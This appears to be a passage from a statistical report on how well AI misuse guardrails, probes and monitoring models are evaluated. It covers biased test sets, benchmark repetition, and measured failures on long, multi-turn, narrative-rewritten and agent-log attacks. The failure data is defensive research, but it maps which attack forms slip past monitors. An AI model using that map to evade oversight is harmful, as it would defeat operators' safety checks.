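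In *Big data, big problems*, a response to an earlier version of the study, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) agreed that their Delphi–Facebook survey overestimated vaccination, but objected to judging it by that alone. They argued that they had designed the survey to detect changes and compare places. They calculated that, for ranking the states by vaccination rate, it was as accurate as a random sample of at least several thousand people a week, and often tens of thousands. They also noted that some respondents may misreport their vaccination status, in which case ρ no longer measures selection alone.

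They argue persuasively that a sample that is useless for estimating a level can still be good for comparisons if its bias is about the same on both sides. Bradley and colleagues also found that the survey ranked states fairly well by May but exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, so we shouldn't take a constant bias for granted.

Guardrail developers often use fixed test sets to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. Suppose the invented operator's new version catches 97% of the covered kinds, up from 95%, but only 30% of the omitted kinds, down from 40%. The new version would score higher on the test, but its true recall would be 0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 30% = 76.9%, and it would miss about 320 more attempts a month than the old one. Tuning a guardrail on the covered kinds could plausibly cause this pattern, so assuming a constant bias is especially risky when comparing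 versions.

### What weighting can and cannot repair

Pollsters often try to correct a lopsided sample by weighting it, or counting some answers more than others so that the mix matches the population. Suppose another team's test has 30 prompts about harassment and 10 about fraud. The team's guardrail catches all 30 harassment prompts and eight of the fraud prompts, for a recall of 95%. If three quarters of the real attempts are fraud and the rest are harassment, the weighted recall is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 80% = 85%.

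This is an improvement, but each fraud prompt now counts nine times as much as each harassment prompt, so the result depends heavily on only ten cases. A standard formula for the effective sample size is n/(1 + v²), where n is the number of prompts and v is the standard deviation of their weights divided by the mean weight. By this formula, the 40 weighted prompts give about as much precision as 17 equally weighted ones. The correction also assumes that the ten fraud prompts resemble real fraud. If they are all polite English sentences and most scammers write something else, counting them nine times as much won't help.

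Weighting can't correct for a kind of misuse that has no examples in the sample. The weight for a kind is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample, which is zero here. Reweighting the other kinds doesn't help either, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest values in it. If the guardrail catches 95% of each of the five kinds in the invented test, the weighted average is 95% whatever the weights are.

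Statisticians call the missing condition positivity, which means that every member of the target population has some chance of being in the sample. The usual corrections assume it, according to Chen, Li and Wu in *Dealing with undercoverage for non-probability survey samples*. *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”* (2022) lists three further assumptions: the characteristics on record explain who ends up in the sample, members enter it independently, and a separate probability survey records the same characteristics. Forty prompts by one small team are unlikely to meet any of these. For example, the writers influence each other and rework their own earlier prompts, so their choices aren't independent.

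A survey can miss people because of the trait it measures. In *Differences in General Health of Internet Users and Non-users*, Schnell, Noack and Torregroza (2017) suggest that health affects whether people are online, and warn that no standard weighting method corrects this type of bias. Sets of handwritten examples may well have the same problem. An attempt that looks innocent is hard for a writer to think of as misuse and hard for a guardrail to recognise, so the test is likely to leave out attempts that the guardrail would miss.

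Weighting often leaves much of the bias in a sample, even with better data than most guardrail teams have. In Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018), weighting removed only about 30% of the original bias, and the choice of variables mattered more than the statistical method. Pew also found that increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5 but left the average bias at 6.3 points.

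The vaccine surveys followed the same pattern. Delphi–Facebook underrepresented people without a four-year degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, and didn't weight by education to correct for this. But Household Pulse did weight by education and race, and it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, the variables that Delphi–Facebook used. The reweighted estimate was two points too high, while Delphi–Facebook's was 11 points too high in the same period, which suggests that careful recruitment had done more than the weights to make Axios–Ipsos accurate.

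An operator can learn the real mix of misuse from a small random sample of its traffic, then use that mix to weight a larger handwritten test. Bethlehem analysed a similar arrangement, in which a small probability survey supplies the weights for a large online one, and found that the large survey's effective size was then of the same order as the small one's. If the operator's random sample contains 20 attempts at misuse, a weighted test of 4,000 handwritten prompts will not be as precise as a test of 4,000 randomly sampled attempts.

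The check would also show roughly how much misuse falls outside the test's five kinds. If that share is 30%, and nobody knows how well the guardrail does on it, true recall could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%. The range is as wide as the omitted share. It is too wide for most decisions, but an operator can defend it, unlike the 95% figure.

### When handpicking is the better choice

A purposive sample is one that people choose for what they expect to learn from it. It is often better than a random sample for finding failures. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 uses a disguise that always defeats the guardrail. A random sample of 40 attempts has only a 4% chance of including one that uses it. A red-teamer who suspects the weakness can write ten such prompts in an hour and test whether they get past the guardrail.

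The red-teamer doesn't need a representative sample to show that the failure exists. One prompt that gets through is enough, provided it really is harmful. But if the guardrail catches all ten, it may still miss an eleventh version, and the result is no evidence about how it handles disguises the red-teamer didn't consider.

Handwritten prompts are also useful for testing guardrails against rare and severe harms, which random samples seldom contain. An operator may need to block requests for help with biological weapons whether they make up one attempt in 100 or one in a million. If specialists write prompts that get past the guardrail, the operator should fix the failure, even without knowing how common it is.

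Purposive samples become a problem when someone uses them to estimate a rate. Matching a sample to the population on a few known characteristics does not make it match on others. A seed set with the right proportions of fraud, harassment and hacking can still have the wrong mix of languages or disguises. Statisticians once hoped this kind of matching would be enough, but Jerzy Neyman showed its limits in 1934, when he introduced modern probability sampling, as Bradley and colleagues recount.

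A random sample doesn't always give a better estimate, because with only 40 cases it has a large sampling error of its own. Suppose the handpicked prompts omitted just 5% of misuse instead of 30%, with recall still at 95% on the covered kinds and 40% on the rest. Their typical error, including both bias and chance, would be 4.4 points, compared with 4.2 for 40 random attempts. An operator that knew it had omitted only 5% could reasonably skip collecting 40 attempts from real traffic. But it can't learn this from the test result, which can be exactly the same for a set omitting 5% as for one omitting 30%.

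An operator can use both random and handpicked samples if it keeps their results separate. Suppose it draws 40 misuse attempts at random and the guardrail catches 31, a recall of 78%. Its red team then finds ten new prompts that get through. If the operator adds these to the 40, measured recall falls to 62% even though the guardrail hasn't changed, and it would fall further if the red team found more such prompts.

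## How closely do existing example sets resemble real misuse?

Teams that need examples of misuse can use published sets of harmful requests, which researchers already reuse to train models, develop attacks and run tests. AdvBench and HarmBench are two of the best known. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports that more than 5,700 papers cite these two sets or the main ones derived from them. Researchers built AdvBench and HarmBench to test whether language models refuse harmful requests. Anyone who uses them to estimate how much misuse a guardrail catches is treating them as a sample of real misuse, which they were not designed to be.

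### How researchers made AdvBench and HarmBench

Andy Zou and colleagues released AdvBench with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced an automatic way to create jailbreaks. To build it, they wrote 50 harmful requests and 100 harmful statements, then had a model without safety training generate more like them. The set most people use contains 520 requests on themes such as malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation.

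Those 520 requests contain few distinct ideas. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) grouped requests for the same thing and counted only 58 different behaviours, hardly more than the 50 requests that people had written. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of the 520 ask for bomb-making instructions. Later users can easily overlook that people wrote only 50 of the requests. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of prompts about malicious code, describes all 520 as curated by hand. It also reports that other researchers now use 129 of them as a separate test of requests for code.

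HarmBench has 510 handwritten behaviours. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 combine the usage policies of four AI companies into one summary, which several of the researchers used as a guide. Of the 400 text-only behaviours, 200 follow the pattern of AdvBench and a similar set from a competition, 100 ask for copyrighted books or lyrics, and 100 come with extra material, such as a voter's profile to use in a misleading email. The researchers chose to make copyright a quarter of the text behaviours. They based their categories partly on lawsuits and debates about regulation, which reflect what worries people more than what users type.

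HarmBench also excludes requests that many people would make for legitimate reasons. This is sensible in a test of refusals, since developers don't want a model to refuse ordinary programmers. But offenders make such requests too. The intruder in Anthropic's account, for example, asked for help with a company's programming interfaces. HarmBench therefore leaves out much of the misuse that is hardest to distinguish from normal use.

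Souly and colleagues included a prompt in their own set, StrongREJECT, only if the latest models from several companies refused it. This rule suits a jailbreak test, which needs prompts that fail without a jailbreak, but it creates a bigger problem for anyone estimating recall. Guardrails probably tend to catch the same prompts that models refuse. If so, being in the set is correlated with being caught (the correlation ρ in Meng's identity), and recall on the set will be too high.

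Many of the prompts also ask for things that offenders could easily get elsewhere. One of HarmBench's creators searched Google for 20 randomly chosen behaviours from each of several sets. They found the requested material for half of the AdvBench behaviours and for none of the HarmBench behaviours that come with extra material. One person searching for 20 items per set gives only a rough estimate, but if an operator weighted attempts by potential harm, much of AdvBench would count for little.

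### What later sets inherit

Later sets copy some of these prompts directly. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) took 18 of its 100 behaviours from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or the competition set, and added 55 new ones. About 10% of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts come from AdvBench, and 70% are new. But exact copying is limited overall. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) pooled 1,973 prompts from five sets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and still had 1,946 after removing duplicates.

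The sets are more alike in where their ideas come from. HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT all drew on AI companies' usage policies. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) went much further, extracting more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents in fields such as finance, law and education, then using models to generate over 100,000 examples that break or respect those rules. Policies are a reasonable sampling frame for a guardrail, since its job is to enforce one. However, they don't record how often people attempt what is forbidden or how they word their attempts, so this method produces examples even for rules that users never break.

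Some researchers have tried to correct lopsided sets by balancing them. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted ten earlier sets into 44 topics and found about three times as many prompts on fraud as on self-harm. Their own set has ten prompts per topic, so animal-related crimes get as many as fraud. Equal numbers make it easier to compare recall across topics, but they don't necessarily match real misuse any better than the earlier sets did. If users attempt fraud three times as often as they ask about self-harm, the earlier sets reflect that ratio more accurately.

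Interviews suggest that the people who build and reuse these sets often accept them without deliberately assessing how representative they are. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, of whom ten reused existing sets and twelve created their own. Some of those who reused a set chose it because little else was available, or because earlier papers had used it and they wanted comparable results. They usually kept its definitions of harm as well. One practitioner considered a set representative because it covered every category in a published taxonomy, which would be true only if the taxonomy were complete and each category contained the right examples.

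Several interviewees noticed the repetition. One said many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially. Another had used BeaverTails, which has more than 100 harmful actions, and found that most were rewordings of the same action. A practitioner who had organised jailbreaking competitions doubted that any set could be called representative, because misuse is "kind of a moving target". That objection applies to a permanent set, but a sample of one month's attempts could still be representative of that month.

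These 22 people are not a representative sample either. The researchers invited 76 people, starting with those whose work had the most downloads and citations. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three worked in industry. Teams inside large AI companies, who can see real traffic, may well choose examples differently.

### How much the prompts repeat each other

Golchin and Wetter measured the repetition in February 2026. They calculated the similarity of every pair of prompts within a set and counted a prompt as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other reached a threshold, which they varied from 0.7 to 0.99. For comparison, they did the same with GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. They cut GSM8K down to the size of each safety set because a prompt in a larger set has more chances to resemble another.

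At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's prompts were near-identical to another prompt, and over 11% were at the stricter threshold of 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with duplicates making up 16% of its prompts at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of the matching mathematics problems.

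The contrast between 11% and 94% may exaggerate the difference in variety. Similarity scores usually depend on wording as well as meaning. Every AdvBench prompt is a command, so requests for tutorials on two different crimes could score as similar. Two mathematics problems that require the same subtraction could score as different because one is about apples and the other is about trains. But the count of 58 behaviours, which relied partly on people reading the prompts, is also evidence of heavy repetition in AdvBench.

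A realistic example set can contain repetition. On the invented chat service, 100 persistent accounts made about half of the attempts, so a random sample of attempts would also contain many near-duplicates. But AdvBench's repeats came from a model imitating 50 requests, and we have no reason to expect them to match the requests that offenders repeat.

Golchin and Wetter also counted the most common phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench, and many of them make a bad intention explicit, such as "without getting caught". They argue that real offenders rarely write this way. That is plausible for careful offenders, but the counts cover only these two sets, and careless offenders may be just as blunt. They also found that models refused overtly alarming wording more reliably than the harmful intent behind it, so a test full of such wording is likely to make safety measures look better than they are.

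### How repetition reduces the information in a test

Suppose staff write 40 test prompts by wording each of five ideas in eight ways. If the guardrail recognises one version, it will probably recognise the other seven, so those seven add little information. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in each household, and they measure it with the design effect.

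Let n be the total number of prompts, m the number in each group, and r the correlation between the results for two prompts in the same group. If the results were independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/n. But each result also has a covariance of rσ² with the m − 1 others in its group, so the variance is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The expression in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size.

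For the staff's test, m is 8. If r is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, so the 40 prompts give about as much precision as nine independent ones, and the standard error rises from 3.4 percentage points to 7.3. An r of 0.5 is a strong correlation. At 95% recall, a guardrail that misses one version of an idea has about a 53% chance of missing any other given version, compared with 5% if the misses were independent.

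AdvBench has 520 prompts covering 58 behaviours, or about nine per behaviour. If r, the correlation between results for prompts in the same group, were 0.5, the design effect would be about 5, and the 520 prompts would give as much information as about 104 independent ones. That number would be about 290 if r were 0.1 and 58 if r were 1. All three figures would be lower once differences in group size were counted, since one group has 24 prompts about bombs. The value of r depends on the guardrail, and a developer can estimate it by checking how often prompts in the same group get the same result.

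Many papers give no margin of error, and those that do rarely allow for correlation between prompts. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that common safety sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. They calculate that if a jailbreak works on 75 of 150 independent prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. If the 150 prompts came in groups of nine, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the interval would run from roughly 32% to 68%.

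Removing repetition from a test would make it more precise but would not fill its gaps in coverage. In the previous section, the staff's 40 prompts were about as accurate as 5.9 random attempts, counting both chance and coverage error. If the prompts are five ideas in eight versions each, the figure falls to 5.2. The drop is small because most of the error came from the kinds of misuse that the staff left out.

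### Why a diverse set can still be unrepresentative

A team might try to improve its set by making the prompts as different from each other as possible. The Vendi score is one way to measure this. It estimates how many truly different items a set contains. The calculation starts with a matrix K of the similarities between all pairs of n items, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, add up to 1. If the items fall into separate groups of identical ones, each nonzero eigenvalue is simply one group's share of the set. The score is

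exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where eigenvalues of zero contribute nothing. Forty identical prompts score 1, and forty completely different ones score 40. Five unrelated groups of eight identical prompts have five eigenvalues of 0.2, so they score 5. Partial similarity counts too: two prompts with a similarity of 0.9 score about 1.2.

A set can have a high Vendi score without resembling real misuse. Suppose 90% of the misuse on a service is nearly identical phishing requests, and the other 10% is spread over many unrelated kinds. A typical random sample of 40 attempts would contain 36 phishing requests and four others. If we treat the phishing requests as identical and the others as unrelated, the sample's Vendi score would be about 1.6. A handpicked set with one phishing request and 39 others, each of an unrelated kind, would score 40.

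If the guardrail catches 95% of the phishing and 50% of everything else, its true recall is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%, but its expected recall on the diverse set is only 51%. The random sample would give a much better estimate of true recall, even though it is repetitive.

The score also depends on how the team measures similarity. If the measure mainly reflects topic, a set can score well even if every prompt is a polite English sentence. The score is also calculated from the set alone, so it contains no information about what people do on the service.

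### Comparisons with real prompts

The direct way to judge a set is to compare it with a random sample of logged attempts at misuse, by topic, length, language and number of turns. Published comparisons of this kind are hard to find. Golchin and Wetter, for example, instead compared harmful prompts with mathematics problems, and *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared five safety sets with each other.

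Those five sets differ widely. One concentrates on privacy and another on self-harm. The median prompt is 55 to 136 characters long in three sets and over 700 in the other two. They can't all resemble misuse on the same service, though each might suit a different one. Bennion and colleagues gave the sets equal weight, and acknowledge that this ignores how likely each kind of prompt is in actual use.

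Some real jailbreak attempts are far longer than typical AdvBench prompts. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) searched the WildChat conversations for ordinary questions about security and privacy. The researchers read the 200 longest prompts and 500 random ones. The long prompts were mostly jailbreak attempts, coding requests and writing tasks with large blocks of pasted text. The researchers then removed everything over 7,000 characters because they had found no relevant questions of that length. They were not studying misuse and did not measure its usual length.

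Makers of example sets sometimes call their prompts realistic on weaker evidence. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a set of 5,717 prompts in Kazakh, describes them as short and similar to typical user queries. It gives their average length, 43 characters, but supporting the claim would also require the length of real Kazakh queries, preferably harmful ones.

Commonly used safety prompts are generally in English, as Beyer and colleagues point out, and a set written in Kazakh at least addresses that gap. Translating existing prompts fills it only partly. Xie and colleagues translated their 440 prompts into several languages, which tests whether a model understands the same requests in those languages but doesn't add the scams or insults that are common where those languages are spoken. An interviewee in South Korea similarly said that a multilingual test is not necessarily multicultural.

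Most research also uses single requests. Of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 worked only on single-turn exchanges. A set of single requests can't represent misuse that is spread over many requests that look harmless, like the intrusion that Anthropic described.

Beyer and colleagues suggest building more realistic sets by hand-picking harmful requests from logs such as WildChat. Searching the logs automatically takes much less work, but it can also produce an unrepresentative set. One interviewee used OpenAI's moderation filter to find harmful prompts in existing conversations, then kept only those whose responses another guardrail, Llama Guard, labelled harmful. A set chosen this way leaves out whatever either filter misses. A team that judged its own examples against this set would not notice if they had the same gaps. Having people read a random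 sample would avoid this, but misuse is so rare that this approach would take much longer.

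## How do guardrails perform on misuse that their examples left out?

The hypothetical operator's guardrail catches 40% of the misuse its staff never wrote about. Real guardrails catch from nearly 0% to nearly 100% of such misuse, and much of the difference depends on what the examples leave out.

A gap of content is a harm that is missing from the examples. If every fraud example is about phishing or investment scams, a plainly worded request for help selling fake concert tickets is in this gap. A gap of form is a familiar harm in an unfamiliar language, length, style or number of turns, such as a phishing request spread over six messages. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a report on a guardrail that the security company Sangfor runs in production, names unfamiliar form and unfamiliar content as the two ways guardrails fail. Rewriting existing examples in other formats may be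 enough to fill a gap of form, but a gap of content requires new ideas about harm.

### Public prompts and newly written ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Allen AI's WildGuard-7B fell from 87.1% to 41.5%.

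These figures measure accuracy, which counts harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. The public set has 500 harmless prompts and the new set has only ten, so a guardrail that let everything through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, an apparent drop of 31 points. Young's overall results are detailed enough to work out recall on each set to within a few points. The recall figures below are ranges because they depend on how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guardrail got right.

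| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three strongest guardrails did catch far fewer of the new prompts, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop in accuracy comes mostly from the different mix of prompts, since it already missed nearly four fifths of the harmful public ones. Young suggests Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which had the smallest drop, may be a better choice against new attacks. But it wrongly blocked about 26% of the harmless prompts, which would mean 2.6 million false alarms a month on the hypothetical service.

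Chance can't explain the large drops. With 145 prompts, the 95% confidence interval around Qwen3Guard's 33.8% runs from about 27% to 42%, and WildGuard's runs from about 34% to 50%. The intervals would be wider if many of the new prompts repeated the same idea, but still far below the public scores.

Young favors the explanation that the guardrails are overfitted to public prompts, perhaps because their training data included the test prompts or close copies (contamination). That is plausible, because most of the harmful public prompts come from a collection of jailbreaks that people used in 2022 and 2023, which gave developers plenty of time to train on them. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove this explanation.

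The new prompts may also be harder to classify. One asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), which many people would consider an acceptable question. In another, the user claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get into the vendor database. Young reports that annotators agreed closely on the labels, but an operator with a different policy might label many of the prompts differently.

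Young wrote the new prompts expecting guardrails to miss them, and names this as a possible source of bias. In 75 of the 145 prompts, the user gives a corporate or research pretext, so the result depends heavily on how guardrails handle those two pretexts. Because the prompts weren't randomly sampled from real misuse, they can't show how much of it would exploit the weakness.

A later test makes contamination less convincing as the whole explanation. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested guardrails on 1,100 harmful prompts, of which they took 420 from existing sets and wrote or generated the other 680. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of the total and WildGuard caught 92.5%. Even if both caught every one of the 420 reused prompts, Qwen3Guard must have caught about 92% of the new ones and WildGuard about 88%. (Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which these figures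 count as harmful. Its recall would otherwise be 82.3%.)

A prompt can be new and still easy to catch. Waibl and colleagues included only clear violations in their set, whereas Young mostly wrote requests that could pass for legitimate work. Real misuse surely includes both kinds, but nobody has measured the proportions, so neither 34% nor 95% is a good estimate of guardrails' recall on real misuse.

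### New harms in familiar wording

Young's new prompts differ from the public ones in both content and form. A cleaner way to test the effect of missing content is to remove one topic from a guardrail's training data and then test the guardrail on that topic with prompts from the same source.

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, did this with four randomly chosen topics. They measured F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged prompts that are actually harmful:

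F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 with the topic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and other illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Leaving out the examples made almost no difference on three of the four topics. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the guardrail learned general signs of unsafe behaviour rather than the vocabulary of each topic. That may be true, but the training data still included categories closely related to some of the withheld topics. For example, it had a separate category for misinformation that causes material harm, so the guardrail was trained on many similar requests.

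Copyright is the exception, probably because the requests don't sound harmful. A request for the full text of a novel uses much the same words as a request for a summary, and the violation depends on a legal rule. If precision were perfect, the drop in F1 would mean that recall fell from 77% to 45%.

Four topics from one dataset are limited evidence, but another result fits the same pattern. Kang and colleagues found that guardrails withstood adversarial attacks better on severe categories of harm than on milder ones, which they attribute partly to the clearer meaning of severe risks. Operators should therefore worry most about omitted harms that resemble ordinary requests. A guardrail trained on examples of phishing will probably flag a request for help with a violent attack, but it may well miss a landlord's request for a polite letter that misleads tenants about their rights.

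Islam and Surdeanu also tested the guardrail on other datasets, where the prompts differ in both form and content. When trained on one dataset, it had an F1 of 86.9 on that dataset's test prompts, 82.1 on a second dataset, and 55.3 on a third, which comes from real conversations between users and a chatbot. F1 tends to fall when harmful prompts are rarer, so part of the drop on the third dataset may be due to a different mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

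### Long inputs and multi-turn conversations

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports one of the most detailed tests of gaps in form. It studies probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). Since the model computes these numbers anyway, a probe adds very little computation. The researchers trained their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

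The researchers chose each probe's threshold on validation data, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. The training, validation and test sets shared no prompts. The test set included all nine kinds of input in the table, but only some of them appeared in training or validation. The table compares two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model given only an instruction to detect such requests. It shows the percentage of attacks that each missed and of harmless inputs that each wrongly flagged.

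| Kind of input | In training | In validation | Averaging probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Long attacks | No | No | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Published jailbreaks | No | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives | No | No | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
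| Harmless short prompts | Yes | Yes | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short security questions | Yes | No | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless multi-turn security talk | Yes | No | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Harmless long coding inputs | No | No | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The averaging probe missed 99% of the long attacks because it gives each token a score and takes the mean. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score +10, and harmless tokens each score −1. On its own, the request's mean score is +10. Inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the mean is almost exactly −1, about the same as for the code alone.

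The windowed probe instead takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average, so the request still scores +10 no matter how much code surrounds it. This probe missed only 3% of the long attacks, although its training data contained none. However, a long input gives the probe many more chances to raise a false alarm. A related design missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs.

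Adding the missing form to the training data also works. Another design, an attention probe, missed 88% of long attacks when the researchers trained it on short inputs and 1.3% when they included long ones. But training on long inputs cost 22 times as much. The researchers also made the long attacks artificially, by inserting short harmful requests into large amounts of code. An offender who spreads the harmful purpose across a whole document might be harder to catch.

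The windowed probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, even though the training data included such attacks. In a multi-turn attack, the user starts with innocent or ambiguous questions and becomes openly malicious only after several turns. Some probes missed far fewer attacks but wrongly flagged many harmless conversations. One missed 5% of multi-turn attacks but flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A low miss rate on an unfamiliar form can mean only that the classifier flags nearly everything in that form.

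Whether a form of attack was in a probe's training data is a poor guide to how well the probe handles it. The windowed probe was trained on multi-turn attacks but did better on long attacks and published jailbreaks, which were not in its training data. It did worst on attacks that a model had rewritten as part of a story, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed a fifth of those.

The opposite shift, from long inputs to short ones, can also reduce recall. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labelled pieces of long sessions in which an AI agent used tools. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces in similar sessions held back from training, but 78.7% of isolated harmful requests at the same threshold. The comparison isn't exact, because the harmful pieces include the agent's actions as well as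 users' requests. But the probe caught requests more often than actions in the long sessions, so this difference doesn't explain the drop.

Alfano and colleagues also found that the probe did worse on sessions from real deployment than on those generated by their own red-teaming system. Training in simulated environments mostly carried over to real ones, at least when both came from the same set of generated sessions. Even with a million training examples, the probe did worse on inputs from other sources.

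### What a probe learns from narrow examples

A classifier can score very well on familiar data without learning much about harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless instructions. On held-back prompts from the same two sets, accuracy was nearly 99% or higher. Across seven language models, however, probes trained on the harmful set ForbiddenQuestions caught at most 7.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 15.2% of those in AdvBench. Probes trained on a different harmful set caught at most 30.5% and 43.4%.

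Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar. For instance, a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these innocent prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o then rephrased them to remove the original sentence pattern, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. The probes had evidently relied heavily on how the harmful prompts were phrased.

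The guardrails also relied on individual words. They raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to "kill" a computer process. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the familiar data, which suggests that telling these particular datasets apart doesn't require a language model's activations.

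This probably explains why recall fell so far. If the harmful training examples are mostly questions and the harmless ones are mostly instructions, a probe can score almost perfectly by treating questions as malicious. AdvBench consists of commands, so the same probe would let most of them through. The polite English of the invented operator's fraud seeds could have a similar effect if the operator wrote its harmless examples in another style.

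Wang and colleagues' results are strong evidence that narrow training data is risky, but they don't show that probes can never learn what harm is, because each probe trained on only one source of harmful examples and one of harmless ones. When the sources are more varied, fewer shortcuts work on all of them. Fomin's classifiers, which trained on 17 datasets at a time, did fairly well on one they hadn't trained on, although Fomin measured how well they ranked examples, not how well they classified them at a fixed cutoff.

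Having few harmful examples is a different problem from having narrow ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports encouraging results from probes trained on very few examples of spam and many normal messages. But spam is a fairly simple concept for modern language models, and the paper warns that the method may not work for more complex or novel behaviour.

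### The same harm in a different format

Many guardrails were trained only on prompts and responses, but companies increasingly want them to check what AI agents do. An agent's log includes its tool calls, their results and its reasoning, so a harmful act may appear as a single line among many.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *UNIGUARD* that the smallest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 85.2 on a standard set of prompts but only 9.8 on a set of agent records. A Qwen3Guard model about seven times larger did no better on the agent records, with an F1 of 8.3.

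They then took 1,000 cases from public datasets and had a model present each one as a prompt, a response, a conversation, and records of one or more agents. They trained the small guardrail on these versions and rewarded it for representing those of the same case similarly. Its F1 on the agent records rose to 66.4, almost the same as GPT-5.2's 66.5. Its F1 on ordinary prompts and responses barely changed.

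The test records came from an outside benchmark with a different log format, so the guardrail hadn't just memorised one layout. Training on the same cases without the reward for similar representations or the related adjustment to the guardrail's confidence still raised F1 to 46.7, which suggests that adding the missing formats provided much of the benefit.

Pham and colleagues claim only that the method helps with unfamiliar formats, not with new kinds of harm. This is still useful to an operator with few examples. If the staff know which formats their examples lack, they may be able to partly make up for them without thinking of any new misuse.

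### General models as monitors

A large general model's training text covers far more kinds of harm than any team could put in a seed set, so the model might detect misuse that the team left out. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) argues that this makes general models better monitors than specialised guardrails.

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* compared five specialised systems with general models that were asked, with no further training, to classify prompts as harmful or benign. The tests, run in January and February 2025, used 990 direct prompts, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised ones. The general models did better overall. Two of the specialised systems caught none of the direct requests in some highly dangerous categories. Some specialised systems flagged anything that looked like a jailbreak, even when the user only wanted a hot chocolate recipe.

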